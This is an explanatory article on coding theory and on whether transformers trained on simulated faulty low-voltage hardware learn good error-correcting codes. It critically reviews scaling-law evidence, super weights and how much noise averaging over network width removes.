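# Do transformers learn error-correcting codes? The evidence and its limits

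## What an error-correcting code is, and what is claimed about transformers

An error-correcting code is a way of storing or sending information with extra symbols, so that a reader can recover the original after some of the symbols have changed. Hard disks, mobile phones, spacecraft and parcel bar codes all use them. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Ordinary transformers are not designed to contain error-correcting codes, but several groups of researchers have found behaviour in trained transformers, and in smaller networks, that looks like error correction. Some models keep working despite random faults in their arithmetic. Others barely respond to small disturbances of their internal state, or compensate for a layer that an experimenter has removed.

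McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, make the most ambitious claim. They trained language models on simulated faulty hardware and interpreted the results as a sign that the models learn "good" error-correcting codes. The claim depends on the exact meaning of "good" in coding theory.

### Two small codes

Suppose a sender wants to get a string of bits, the message, to a receiver. An encoder turns the message into a longer string, the codeword, and sends it through a channel, which is whatever carries it to the receiver, such as a telephone line or a disk that someone writes today and reads next year. The channel adds noise, meaning that it changes some of the symbols. A decoder uses the damaged string to work out the codeword, and so the message. MacKay (2003), a standard textbook on information theory, contrasts this with the physical solution, which is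 to build a better channel with more reliable parts, stronger signals or cooler circuits. A code leaves the channel as it is but requires extra symbols and computation.

The simplest model of noise flips each bit independently with some probability p, the fault rate. The simplest code for correcting these flips sends every bit three times, 000 for a 0 and 111 for a 1, and the decoder takes a majority vote, so it reads 010 as 0. The vote is wrong only when at least two of the three copies flip, which happens with probability 3p²(1−p) + p³. At a fault rate of 0.01, the code reduces the error rate to 0.000298, or about three in ten thousand. But it sends three bits for each bit of the message, so its rate, the share of transmitted symbols that carries the message, is 1/3.

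The vote works because 000 and 111 differ in all three positions. The distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ, and the smallest distance between any two codewords determines how many errors a code can correct. With a smallest distance of 3, a string with one error is at distance 1 from the right codeword and at least 2 from every other. In general, a code with smallest distance D can correct up to (D−1)/2 errors, rounded down. With a smallest distance of 2, a decoder can detect a single error but cannot correct it. For example, if a code appends one bit to make the number of 1s even, 10000 must contain an error, but it is one flip away from both 00000 and 10001, so the decoder cannot tell which was sent.

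Richard Hamming, working at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found a cheaper way to reach distance 3. His (7,4) code turns four message bits into seven. In the version that MacKay uses, the first four bits of the codeword are the message itself, and each of the last three makes a certain group of bits add up to an even number:

- bit 5 does this for the group 1, 2, 3, 5;
- bit 6 does it for the group 2, 3, 4, 6;
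- bit 7 does it for the group 1, 3, 4, 7.

The message 1000 becomes 1000101. If the channel flips the second bit, 1100101 arrives. The decoder recomputes the three sums and finds that those for bits 5 and 6 are odd, while the sum for bit 7 is even. Bit 2 is the only bit that is in both failing groups but not in the passing one, so the decoder flips it back. Each of the seven possible single errors produces a different pattern of failed checks, so the decoder can locate the error without knowing the message.

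The code cannot correct two errors in the same codeword. If the channel flips bits 3 and 7, the same checks fail as if only bit 2 had flipped. The decoder therefore flips bit 2 and ends up at 1110100, a valid codeword for the wrong message. A code given more errors than it can correct can return a wrong answer with no sign of failure, so sensible output from a network under noise does not by itself show that the network corrected the errors.

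| Scheme, for a four-bit message | Bits sent | Rate | Smallest distance | Chance of a wrong message at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.9% |
| Three copies of each bit | 12 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.12% |
| Hamming (7,4) | 7 | 4/7 | 3 | 0.20% |

Both codes correct any single error. Three-fold repetition does slightly better at this noise level because it can also correct several errors if each affects a different message bit, but it sends nearly twice as many symbols.

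### Why repetition gets more expensive as a system grows

For short messages, the two codes seem to differ only in efficiency. The difference becomes qualitative as the message gets longer, because errors can occur in more places.

Suppose again that p = 0.01, and that we want a chance of roughly 1% that any bit of the message comes out wrong. A message of a thousand bits then needs five copies of each bit, a million bits need nine, and a billion need thirteen. Every thousand-fold growth in the message requires about four more copies, so the rate falls from 1/5 to 1/9 to 1/13 and continues towards zero. More noise also requires more copies. At p = 0.1, MacKay calculates that reducing the error probability of a single bit to 10⁻¹⁵ takes about sixty.

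Making a Hamming code longer does not help either. Bun's lecture notes *Existential Bounds, Reed-Solomon Codes* (2022) use Hamming and Hadamard codes to show the two extremes of the trade-off between rate and distance. As Hamming codes get longer, their rate approaches 1, but their smallest distance stays at 3. Their relative distance, which is the smallest distance divided by the length n, is therefore only 3/n. At p = 0.01, a codeword of a thousand bits will typically contain about ten errors, but the code can correct only one. In a Hadamard code, any two codewords differ in half of all positions, but the rate falls toward 0 as the code gets longer.

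A family of codes is good if its rate and its relative distance both stay above some fixed positive value as the length increases. This helps mostly because of the law of large numbers. A code of length n and relative distance δ can correct nearly δn/2 errors. Noise at rate p causes about pn errors, and the actual fraction of errors tends to get closer to p as blocks get longer. So if p is below δ/2, the decoder fails less and less often as the block grows, while the overhead stays the same fraction of the whole. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that, for independent flips at p = 0.01, long codes exist with any rate up to about 0.92 and an arbitrarily small chance of failure. These codes spread each piece of the message over many symbols, so that the symbols protect one another.

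McCourt and colleagues apply this contrast to neural networks. If a network can protect itself only by something like repetition, the fraction of it that does useful work must shrink towards zero as networks grow, but if it can learn a good code, some fixed fraction remains useful at any size. "Good" describes how a family of codes behaves as its length goes to infinity, so no single code or network can be good or bad in this sense. Evidence that networks learn good codes therefore has to come from networks of several sizes, together with an argument about what happens beyond the largest.

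### From bits to vectors

The internal state of a transformer consists of real numbers, so counting the positions that differ no longer works as it stands. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, spell out a neat translation. Write every 0 in a codeword as +1 and every 1 as −1, then divide by √n, which gives a vector of length 1. The inner product of two such vectors (multiply matching entries and add up the results) measures how far they point the same way: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. Matching bits push the sum up and differing bits push it down, so for two codewords at distance Δ

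inner product = 1 − 2Δ/n.

The Hamming codewords 0000000 and 1000101 differ in three of their seven positions, so their vectors have an inner product of 1/7. Codewords that differ in exactly half their positions become perpendicular vectors. If two codewords differ in Δ of n positions, the squared straight-line distance between their vectors is 4Δ/n, so codewords that differ in more bits are also farther apart in space. A decoder can therefore still choose the nearest codeword, and it will be right whenever the noise has moved the vector by less than half the smallest distance between codewords.

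Noise in a space of real numbers usually changes every coordinate slightly instead of flipping a few completely. The rate is also harder to define. A single real number of unlimited precision could encode a message of any length, so the number of dimensions limits the message only once we specify how finely the receiver can distinguish values. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting limit. For example, with coordinates between −1 and 1 and a resolution of 0.5, each dimension can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits.

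The third difficulty is that a code needs a gap between its allowed patterns. If a network represents a quantity by a strength that varies continuously, two allowed patterns can be arbitrarily close together, so small errors in that strength cannot be corrected. This is true even if the directions along which the network represents different quantities are well separated.

### The parts of a transformer

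A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table called the embedding gives each token a starting vector. The model then keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. What an early layer adds therefore remains available to later layers unless something cancels it.

The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It takes the inner products of a query vector computed for one token with key vectors computed for the others, and turns the results into weights. The token then receives a weighted average of value vectors computed from those other tokens. A feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result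 by a second matrix. The nonlinear function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers usually call the entries between the two multiplications the transformer's neurons. Activations are the values that neurons or the residual stream have for a particular input.

A final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives the model's probabilities for the next token. Only the relative sizes of the logits matter, so a disturbance inside the network can shift every logit without changing which token is most likely.

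No part of this layout is labelled an "encoder", "channel" or "decoder" in the coding-theory sense. The residual stream is the obvious candidate for a channel, because early layers write to it and later layers read from it. But those layers also transform what they read, whereas a channel such as a telephone line is supposed to carry a message unchanged.

### Features that share space

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes internally, mostly describe the residual stream in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that the activation vector extends further in that direction the more strongly the property is present. Mack and colleagues complain that the word "feature" is also used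 for a direction that an analysis tool has returned and for a component that the rest of the computation depends on, and these need not be the same.

A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a model represents more than m features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, which is the spurious activity that one active feature produces along the directions of others.

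Shi and colleagues give a small example with three features in a plane, whose directions are 120° apart. The inner product between any two directions is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading the vector along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two negative values are interference, and a ReLU removes them, leaving the correct values 1, 0, 0. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 1/2, 1/2, 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. When all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

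The ReLU acts here like a very small decoder, and the inputs with at most one active feature act like a set of allowed patterns. But an error-correcting code makes a message longer, while superposition seems to do the opposite by squeezing three features into two dimensions. Any redundancy has to come from sparsity. Most features are absent from most inputs, so the network receives only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

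### Three things that the literature calls error

Hardware faults are errors in the arithmetic itself. A chip running at very low voltage saves energy but occasionally gets a product wrong, at random and differently each time the model runs. McCourt and colleagues study this kind of noise, which is the closest of the three to a textbook channel. However, part of the coding happens outside the network. The chip they simulate uses its own code to detect faulty results and discards the affected terms, so the model has to work without them.

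Interference arises inside the network, even when the hardware works correctly. The same input produces the same interference every time, so it is not random in the way hardware errors are. It is also present throughout training, so training can reduce it directly, either by rearranging directions or by adding a step that removes it.

Experimenters introduce the third kind when they add a random vector to the residual stream, delete a component (ablation), or push the activations along a chosen direction (steering), and then observe how the output changes. They often do this to find out whether a feature matters for behaviour, and Shi and colleagues count ablation and steering as evidence on that question. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately include such disturbances, so if a network resists them, the resistance is a side effect of something else, which takes further work to identify.

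A result about one of these does not carry over to the others without an argument, because how much a code corrects depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are. For example, a three-fold repetition code turns a four-bit message into twelve symbols. It can correct four errors if each affects a different message bit, but it fails if two errors affect copies of the same message bit.

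### Codes that people supply

Some transformers work with error-correcting codes because engineers built them to, so they provide little evidence about what an ordinary transformer learns. In *Error Correction Code Transformer*, Choukroun and Wolf trained a transformer to decode standard telecommunication codes from a noisy radio-style channel. Its input consists of the received values and the outcomes of the parity checks, and a mask allows attention only between positions that a check connects. The network beat earlier neural decoders by wide margins on several codes. But the researchers supplied the code and derived the mask from its parity-check matrix, and another device had already added the redundancy to the message, so the network learned only how to decode.

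Mack and colleagues also set the spacing of feature directions by design, in an architecture meant to make a model's features easy to inspect. They use a classical code to generate the directions by formula, up to about a million of them in 1,024 dimensions, with no two overlapping by more than about 0.06. An engineer fighting noise would need only large distances between codewords, but they want distances close to half the codeword length, so that the directions are nearly at right angles.

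### Four questions for any claimed code

If nobody designed a code into a network, saying that it learned one needs some justification, because many things are robust without being codes. A thick rope, for example, survives the loss of a few strands. Four questions help to distinguish codes from other kinds of robustness.

- What is the noise? An answer should give its source, its size or frequency, and whether the network met it during training.

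- Where is the redundancy? A code uses only a few of the patterns that its space has room for. Someone who claims to have found one should be able to say what the allowed patterns are and which extra neurons, weights or dimensions keep them apart.

- What does the decoding? Some identifiable step has to bring a corrupted pattern back towards the right one. A network can also come through damage unharmed because later layers make no use of the damaged part, and in that case nothing has undergone repair. Comparing the disturbed state with the clean one before and after the supposed decoder is a fair test, provided that the step does not also erase differences between inputs that ought to stay distinct.

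- Does it beat repetition? Averaging over many noisy copies makes a network robust too, and it requires nothing cleverer than spare capacity. At one fixed size the two can be hard to distinguish, as three copies of a bit and the (7,4) code both mend a single error. The difference shows in how the cost of protection changes as the network grows.

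## Language models trained on faulty arithmetic

McCourt and colleagues studied whether language models can learn to work despite the mistakes that chips make at very low voltage, and whether this gets easier or harder as models grow. Lowering the voltage could save a lot of energy, because the energy needed to switch a logic gate rises with the square of the voltage. Other groups had already made models with billions of weights tolerant of faulty hardware, but each at only one size, so their results could not distinguish a good code from repetition. McCourt and colleagues therefore trained models of many sizes.

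The paper calls a model fault-hardened if it is trained with the same faults that will occur in use, and fault-blind if it is trained on perfect arithmetic.

### How the simulated hardware fails

Almost all of a transformer's arithmetic consists of matrix products, each made up of many dot products. The simulated chip computes each dot product with a chain of small circuits, each of which multiplies one pair of entries and adds the result to a running total. The chip checks the total after every four pairs. If the check fails, it discards the last four products and continues from the total before them. This has the same effect as setting four neighbouring entries in one of the two vectors to zero.

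The check compares remainders. Suppose the four products are 5×6, 4×3, 2×9 and 7×1, which add up to 67. A second, much smaller circuit does the same sum using only remainders after division by 7, and gets 4. Since 67 also leaves a remainder of 4, the check passes. If a fault flips the binary digit worth 8, the total becomes 75, which leaves 5, and the chip discards the block. This check catches any single flipped digit in the total, because no power of two is a multiple of 7, but it would miss an error of 14. The simulation assumes the hardware catches every error.

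The hardware uses a small error-detecting code, designed by engineers, to turn errors of any size into missing contributions. McCourt and colleagues rely on the model to tolerate those gaps because detecting an error takes much less circuitry than correcting it. In their example with 12-bit numbers, carrying a 3-bit remainder enlarges the circuit by only a few percent, while a circuit that also corrected the error could easily be larger than the multipliers it protects.

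In the experiments, each block of four disappears independently with probability p. A dot product over 512 entries has 128 blocks, so even at p = 0.01, about 72% of such dot products lose at least one block. At p = 0.2, each loses about 26 blocks on average.

In the attention layers, the faults affect multiplication by the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, the two products that compare queries with keys and average the values, and multiplication by the matrix that processes the result. In the feed-forward layers, they affect multiplication by all three matrices. Models built like Meta's Llama apply two of these matrices side by side and multiply their outputs together. The third, the down-projection, turns the result into an addition to the residual stream. The affected matrix multiplications make up more than 99% of the operations in large models.

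Everything else runs without faults: the embedding table, the final matrix that produces the logits, the normalisation steps, the position encoding, the nonlinear functions and the additions to the residual stream. The residual stream therefore carries its contents perfectly, and errors enter only through the layers' computations.

Each time the model runs, the simulation draws new faults for every sequence and applies the same faults to all tokens in that sequence. The model therefore cannot learn to avoid specific broken parts, as it could on a single damaged chip. It also gains little by repeating a calculation at a later token, since the same weights are missing there too. Dropping random weights during training is an older technique called DropConnect. Researchers introduced it to prevent overfitting and normally switch it off after training, but the simulation keeps dropping weights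 when the trained model is used.

The chip that would produce such faults does not exist yet. McCourt, Fiete and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic* and call it LENNA, for Low Energy Neural Network Accelerator. They simulated arithmetic circuits at roughly 80 to 130 millivolts, whereas today's processors mostly run at around 1 volt. At such low voltages, small manufacturing differences often leave a gate unable to restore a weakened signal. But a failed gate weakens the signal only a little further, and a healthy gate downstream can restore it. The circuit therefore gives a wrong answer only when a cluster of gates fails together, about eight at the lowest voltage tested.

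This deals with permanent defects. Random errors from timing and heat remain, and p represents these in the language-model experiments. The hardware paper proposes handling them with codes that correct errors as well as detect them, for example by storing a 12-bit number in 19 bits. A chip with such codes would pass fewer faults to the model than one that only detects them. Both papers rely on simulation, and neither measures how p depends on voltage in a physical chip, so how much energy a chip would save by tolerating a given fault rate is still unknown.

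### Sixteen sizes and seventeen fault rates

McCourt and colleagues trained Llama-2-style models of sixteen sizes, from 7.9 million to 930 million parameters, keeping the proportions of the architecture nearly constant. The training text was FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. They used seventeen fault rates between 0 and 0.2 and trained each combination of size and fault rate twice, with different random seeds. They measured performance on two billion tokens of held-out text, after removing near-duplicates of the training documents.

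The ten smaller sizes, up to 110 million parameters, received 10, 20, 80 or 320 training tokens per parameter. The six larger sizes received only 10 or 20, because completing the series would have taken about ten times as much computation as the rest of the sweep. The main grid has 1,768 models, and the whole project took about 40,000 GPU-hours. The researchers would like to know the answer for models with 10¹¹ parameters, about a hundred times the size of the largest model in the project.

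### Useful capacity

The loss of a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token, and lower is better. McCourt and colleagues write L(p, N, D) for the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens at fault rate p. They then ask how large a fault-free model would have to be to reach the same loss. That size is η, defined by

L(0, η, D) = L(p, N, D).

The useful capacity of the fault-hardened model is η/N. If a model with N = 400 million parameters performs as well under faults as a clean model with η = 100 million, its useful capacity is 1/4. The researchers treat this fraction as analogous to a code's rate. The analogy is loose because η/N compares the models' performance and doesn't identify particular parameters as message or redundancy.

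McCourt and colleagues found that η/N falls at first as N grows, then rises again beyond a certain size. With something like repetition, it should instead fall smoothly towards zero.

The recovery comes from one extra term in a scaling law, which is a formula for how loss depends on model size and training data. Their law has three parts:

L(p, N, D) = E(p) + L_N + L_D.

E is a floor that no amount of size or data can lower. L_N is the extra loss that comes from limited size, and L_D the extra loss that comes from limited data. For the size part they use

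L_N = exp(α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²), where n = ln(N/N₀) and N₀ is 40 million.

The coefficients α₀, α₁ and α₂ can differ between fault rates. Without the last term, this is the standard scaling law, a power law with exponent α₁, in which each doubling of N reduces L_N by the same percentage. When α₂ is positive, the percentage reduction per doubling increases with model size. The local exponent, which measures how fast L_N falls at a given size, is α₁ + 2α₂n.

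To obtain η, suppose that training data is unlimited, so that L_D vanishes, and that faults do not change the floor. Setting the size parts of the clean and the fault-hardened model equal and solving for η gives

ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²,

with c₀ = [α₀(p) − α₀(0)]/α₁(0), c₁ = 1 − α₁(p)/α₁(0) and c₂ = α₂(p)/α₁(0). This is a parabola that opens upwards, with its lowest point at n = c₁/(2c₂). At this point the local exponent of the fault-hardened models equals that of the clean ones. Below it, the clean models improve faster with size and the gap widens. Above it, the fault-hardened models improve faster and begin to catch up.

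In an invented example, the clean models have an exponent of 0.30, and the faulty models have α₁ = 0.24, α₂ = 0.02 and an α₀ 0.15 higher than that of the clean models.

| Parameters | Local exponent with faults | Exponent without faults | Useful capacity η/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 40 million | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 179 million | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 930 million | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

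In the real fits, α₁ keeps falling as faults become more frequent, while α₂ rises and then levels off at high fault rates. McCourt and colleagues read this as a hint of two regimes, one in which models learn to correct increasingly severe errors and one in which the errors overwhelm them.

The curvature itself looks well supported within the tested range. When the standard law was fitted to the models with faults, the misfit varied systematically with N. With the extra term, most of the remaining misfit was about the size of the variation between repeated runs. In refits to 1,500 random resamples of the runs, α₂ was almost uncorrelated with the other coefficients.

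They say that the trend is visible in the raw data without the specific formula for N. Their check does avoid that formula, but it still subtracts a fitted estimate of L_D and uses the fitted law for clean models to convert losses into η. These fits matter most for the six largest sizes, which show whether capacity recovers. None of those models received more than 20 tokens per parameter, so estimating their performance with unlimited data requires assuming that L_D has the same form in large models as in small ones.

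### The price in training data

Fault-hardened models also need more text. McCourt and colleagues describe the data part of the loss with a power law, L_D = exp(β₀ − β₁d), where d = ln(D/D₀) and D₀ is 40 million tokens. The exponent β₁ falls as p rises, so each additional token helps less.

They express the cost by asking how many tokens, δ, a fault-free model would need to reach the same L_D. This gives

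ln(D/δ) = [β₀(p) − β₀(0)]/β₁(0) + [1 − β₁(p)/β₁(0)]d.

The first term is a fixed overhead, and the second grows with the amount of training. For example, if faults reduced β₁ by 10%, every tenfold increase in D would raise the ratio D/δ by another 26%.

Useful capacity doesn't include this cost, because it describes models with unlimited data. A fault-hardened model could therefore have a high η/N and still be expensive to train. Whether cheaper hardware would make up for that depends partly on how much people use the model after training.

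### What faults do to ordinary models

To see what happens without fault training, McCourt and colleagues trained one 50-million-parameter architecture on eight amounts of data, the largest about a hundred times the smallest. They used six training fault rates and eight random seeds for each condition, then ran the trained models at various fault rates.

Language models normally improve with more training data. When fault-blind models ran under faults, more data helped less as the fault rate rose, and past a certain rate it increased the loss. Further training also seemed to stop helping earlier at higher fault rates. A scaling law that predicts steady improvement therefore does not hold for these models.

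The researchers then looked at how the predictions change, and separated the damage into two parts. Part of the change is what they call heating. In the formula that turns logits a_k into probabilities,

probability of token k ∝ exp(a_k/τ),

τ is the temperature, and a higher τ spreads the probability more evenly over the possible tokens. Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At τ = 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At τ = 2 they are 51%, 31% and 19%. The order is the same, and doubling all the logits would restore the original prediction exactly. If heating were the only problem, the remedy would be to multiply the logits by a number that depends on p.

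The rest of the damage is scrambling of the logits, which no change in temperature can correct. For example, a fault that changes the logits from 2, 1, 0 to 1, 2, 0 makes the second token more likely than the first at every temperature.

To measure the two parts, the researchers recorded each model's clean prediction P for 256 contexts, along with its prediction Q under faults, averaged over 1,000 independent draws of faults. For each model and fault rate, they found the single temperature that brings the clean predictions as close as possible to the faulty ones, and called the adjusted prediction P\*. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when they are identical. The total damage then splits exactly, when summed over the contexts:

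D(Q|P) = D(Q|P\*) + D(P\*|P).

The last term is the heating, and D(Q|P\*) is the scrambling that remains after the best possible change of temperature.

The temperature of fault-blind models rose rapidly as soon as the fault rate exceeded zero, and they quickly lost capacity to scrambling. Both effects were worse in models trained on more data. Fault-hardened models kept a constant temperature and lost almost no capacity to scrambling until the fault rate exceeded their training rate. This contrast is the most direct sign in the paper that training under faults produces a different kind of network, since it is based on comparing each model with its own clean output and doesn't depend on extrapolating a curve.

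However, averaging over 1,000 draws limits what can be concluded from the result. If single runs are confident but disagree about the next token, their average is spread out and looks like heating. The average can also stay close to the clean prediction even when single runs do not, and on a real chip the model would usually run only once per token.

### Super weights as a possible cause

McCourt and colleagues link the collapse of fault-blind models to an earlier finding. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero destroys the model's ability to write text. Its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles rose from 5.67 to 1,211. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) Its average accuracy on a range of tests fell from 70% to 35%.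 Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights instead, some of them larger than that one, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Most of the models they examined have no more than three such weights, and none has more than six. All are in the down-projection of a feed-forward layer, usually an early one. The weight multiplies an already large input and produces a huge value, called a super activation, in one coordinate of the residual stream. This value keeps the same size and position through the later layers, whatever the prompt. When the researchers removed the super weight but restored the super activation, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

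Removing the super weight from Llama-7B does damage that resembles what faults do to a fault-blind model. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, the most likely next token is "the", at 9%. The removal spreads probability more evenly across tokens and changes their ranking.

The simulated faults affect down-projections. At p = 0.01, any given weight is missing for one sequence in a hundred, so a model with one super weight would fail badly on about 1% of texts from this cause alone. But the same faults also remove 1% of the other weights in the affected matrices, which in a seven-billion-parameter model means tens of millions at once. These small losses could add up to serious damage even if no single weight were critical. McCourt and colleagues do not report looking for super weights in their models, so super weights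 remain a plausible but untested explanation.

It is also unclear how common super weights are. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights at the positions that Yu and colleagues had published for five models. Perplexity rose sharply in all five, 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B. In five other models they chose weights by size alone, and removing these had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but the second five models may have super weights that a search by size misses. Yu and colleagues located super weights by the spikes they cause in activations, and had noted that the super weight need not be the largest.

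More training makes fault-blind models more fragile, and McCourt and colleagues explain this by saying that the number of these single points of failure grows during training. They cite *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025), which followed the nine open Pythia language models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through their saved training stages. But that study measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median one in each layer, and did not count super weights. In the middle layers this ratio kept rising until training ended, while in the first few and last few layers it usually peaked early and then declined.

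The study therefore supports the narrower claim that the largest activations in the middle layers become more extreme with training. That could still make a network more vulnerable, but the effect is much weaker in small models. By the end of training, the ratio had reached 3,200 in the largest Pythia model but only 83 in the smallest. The usual definition of a massive activation requires a ratio of at least 1,000. McCourt and colleagues observed the harm from extra training in a model with 50 million parameters, near the small end of the Pythia range, where super activations may be too mild to explain it.

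### From a measured curve to a conjecture

McCourt and colleagues found that, between 7.9 and 930 million parameters and under this type of fault, fault-hardened models follow a scaling law with positive curvature, and that the useful capacity calculated from it falls and then recovers. They say this "strongly suggests" that the models learn good codes, but elsewhere they call the results "consistent with" good codes. The second wording is safer because they did not examine whether other kinds of redundancy, such as better averaging in wider layers, could produce the same curvature. They are not surprised that training would discover codes, citing their own earlier principle that adaptive systems tend towards fault-tolerant solutions. They compare such codes to the one that grid cells in the brain use to represent position.

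Their conjecture is about infinitely large models. It holds that there is a threshold fault rate p_th above zero, such that for every p below it

η/N ≥ c in the limit of unlimited size and data,

for some constant c greater than 0 and at most 1. They call a model with this property formally fault-tolerant.

The experiments cannot reach this limit, where the outcome depends on the floor E. Suppose faults raise the floor by Δ. As models grow, L_N shrinks, and once it is much smaller than Δ, the fault-hardened model hardly improves. A clean model of some fixed size can then match the fault-hardened model, however many parameters the fault-hardened model has, so η stops growing and η/N falls towards zero. If Δ is still small compared with L_N when η/N approaches 1, McCourt and colleagues expect the capacity to level off near 1 instead. Even in their largest models, L_N was about half the size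 of the floor, so they could not measure Δ and fixed E at 1.55 for all fault rates.

Taken literally, their formula never settles at a constant. Useful capacity eventually goes to zero for any positive Δ. If Δ is zero, the parabola keeps rising past 1, which would mean that a model on faulty hardware outperforms a clean model of the same size. In the invented example above, the parabola would pass 1 at about 4 billion parameters. So the conjectured plateau is possible only if the scaling law changes somewhere beyond the tested sizes.

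In practice, the infinite limit matters less than whether a fault-hardened model with around 10¹¹ parameters, running on low-energy hardware, would beat a conventional model on a conventional chip by enough to justify switching. McCourt and colleagues estimate that extending the experiment to that scale would take around 10⁸ GPU-hours, some 2,500 times what they used and similar to the training budget of Meta's Llama 3 405B. As a first step that needs less compute, they suggest training on simple or synthetic data, where even small models get close to the floor. If fault tolerance held there, and still held as the data became less predictable and the floor rose, the large experiment would be more promising.

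Another test, which needs no further training, is to look inside the models for a set of allowed patterns or a decoding step. McCourt and colleagues have not done this, but they have published the trained weights, several terabytes in all, so others could. No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared.

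## Whether the scaling curve shows good codes or simple averaging

Nobody has yet looked for a code inside the fault-hardened models, so the case for one rests on the shape of a curve. McCourt and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. If the models protected themselves by something like repetition, useful capacity η/N would fall steadily towards zero as they grew.
2. Useful capacity falls at first, but recovers beyond a certain size.
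3. So the models probably use good codes, whose overhead stays a fixed fraction at any length.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, that repetition and good codes are the only serious candidates.

### What repetition would predict

The first premise comes from messages in which every bit has to arrive intact. Even for these messages, the number of copies needed grows slowly. With the same fault rate and target as in the earlier example, a message of 7.9 million bits needs eleven copies of each bit, and one of 930 million bits needs thirteen. If networks behaved like such messages, their useful share would fall only from 1/11 to 1/13 across the range of tested sizes. A modest effect in the other direction could hide a decline that small.

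A language model also doesn't need every internal quantity to be right. Its loss is an average over many predictions, and a small error in one neuron usually raises it only slightly. If one wrong bit in three thousand is acceptable, three copies of each bit are enough, however long the message is, and the rate stays at 1/3. So a constant useful capacity would not rule out repetition.

The premise becomes somewhat more plausible again because larger models have to be more precise. The loss from limited size shrinks as N grows, so a fixed amount of damage from faults would soon exceed it. Useful capacity can hold steady only if the damage shrinks at least as fast as that loss. The argument therefore depends on how quickly simple averaging reduces the damage as networks get wider.

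Good codes do not exactly predict the observed shape either. A longer code can have a higher rate at the same reliability, which fits the recovery in capacity but doesn't explain the initial fall.

### How much noise width averages away

*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) works out two extreme cases for a layer of w neurons that each fail with a small probability p. If the output is the average of w interchangeable neurons, the variance of the error is p/w. If the output depends on a single neuron, the variance is p, however many neurons are added. The main theorem extends the 1/w rate to deeper networks, provided that faults are rare, layers are wide, and a wider network computes the same function with a finer-grained version of the same structure. Duplicating neurons meets the last condition, so the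 theorem covers simple repetition, which needs no decoder beyond the sum that the next layer already computes.

The same calculation works for the simulated chip, which drops blocks of four entries. Take a dot product over w entries, and suppose that every term equals 1. Faults lower the sum by a fraction p on average, and the model can compensate for that with slightly larger weights. What remains is random variation, whose size relative to the sum is

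√(p(1−p) / (w/4)).

At p = 0.01 this is about 0.9% for a width of 512 and 0.6% for 1,024, so width alone averages the noise away.

If the terms have random signs, most of them cancel, and the sum is about √w. The missing terms add up to about √(pw). The ratio of the missing terms' sum to the full sum is therefore about √p, or 10%, at any width.

Real networks lie between these two cases. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) measured where, because this affects how fast a network of a given width can safely learn. The paper used an exponent that describes how the output of a matrix product grows with width, for weights and activations of a given typical size. The exponent is 0.5 when the terms have random signs and 1 when their signs agree. In transformers with 1.9 billion parameters, trained with the Adam optimiser, it started at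 0.5 and rose during training, but stayed below about 0.8 in the feed-forward layers. The values were similar across the three model sizes compared.

| How the terms combine, at p = 0.01 | Error at width 512 | Error at width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| All agree (exponent 1) | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Partly agree (exponent 0.75) | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Random signs (exponent 0.5) | 10% | 10% |

The middle row assumes many small terms that tend slightly in the same direction. A sum dominated by one enormous product can also have a high exponent, but in that case a single fault does great damage, as with super weights. The exponent alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

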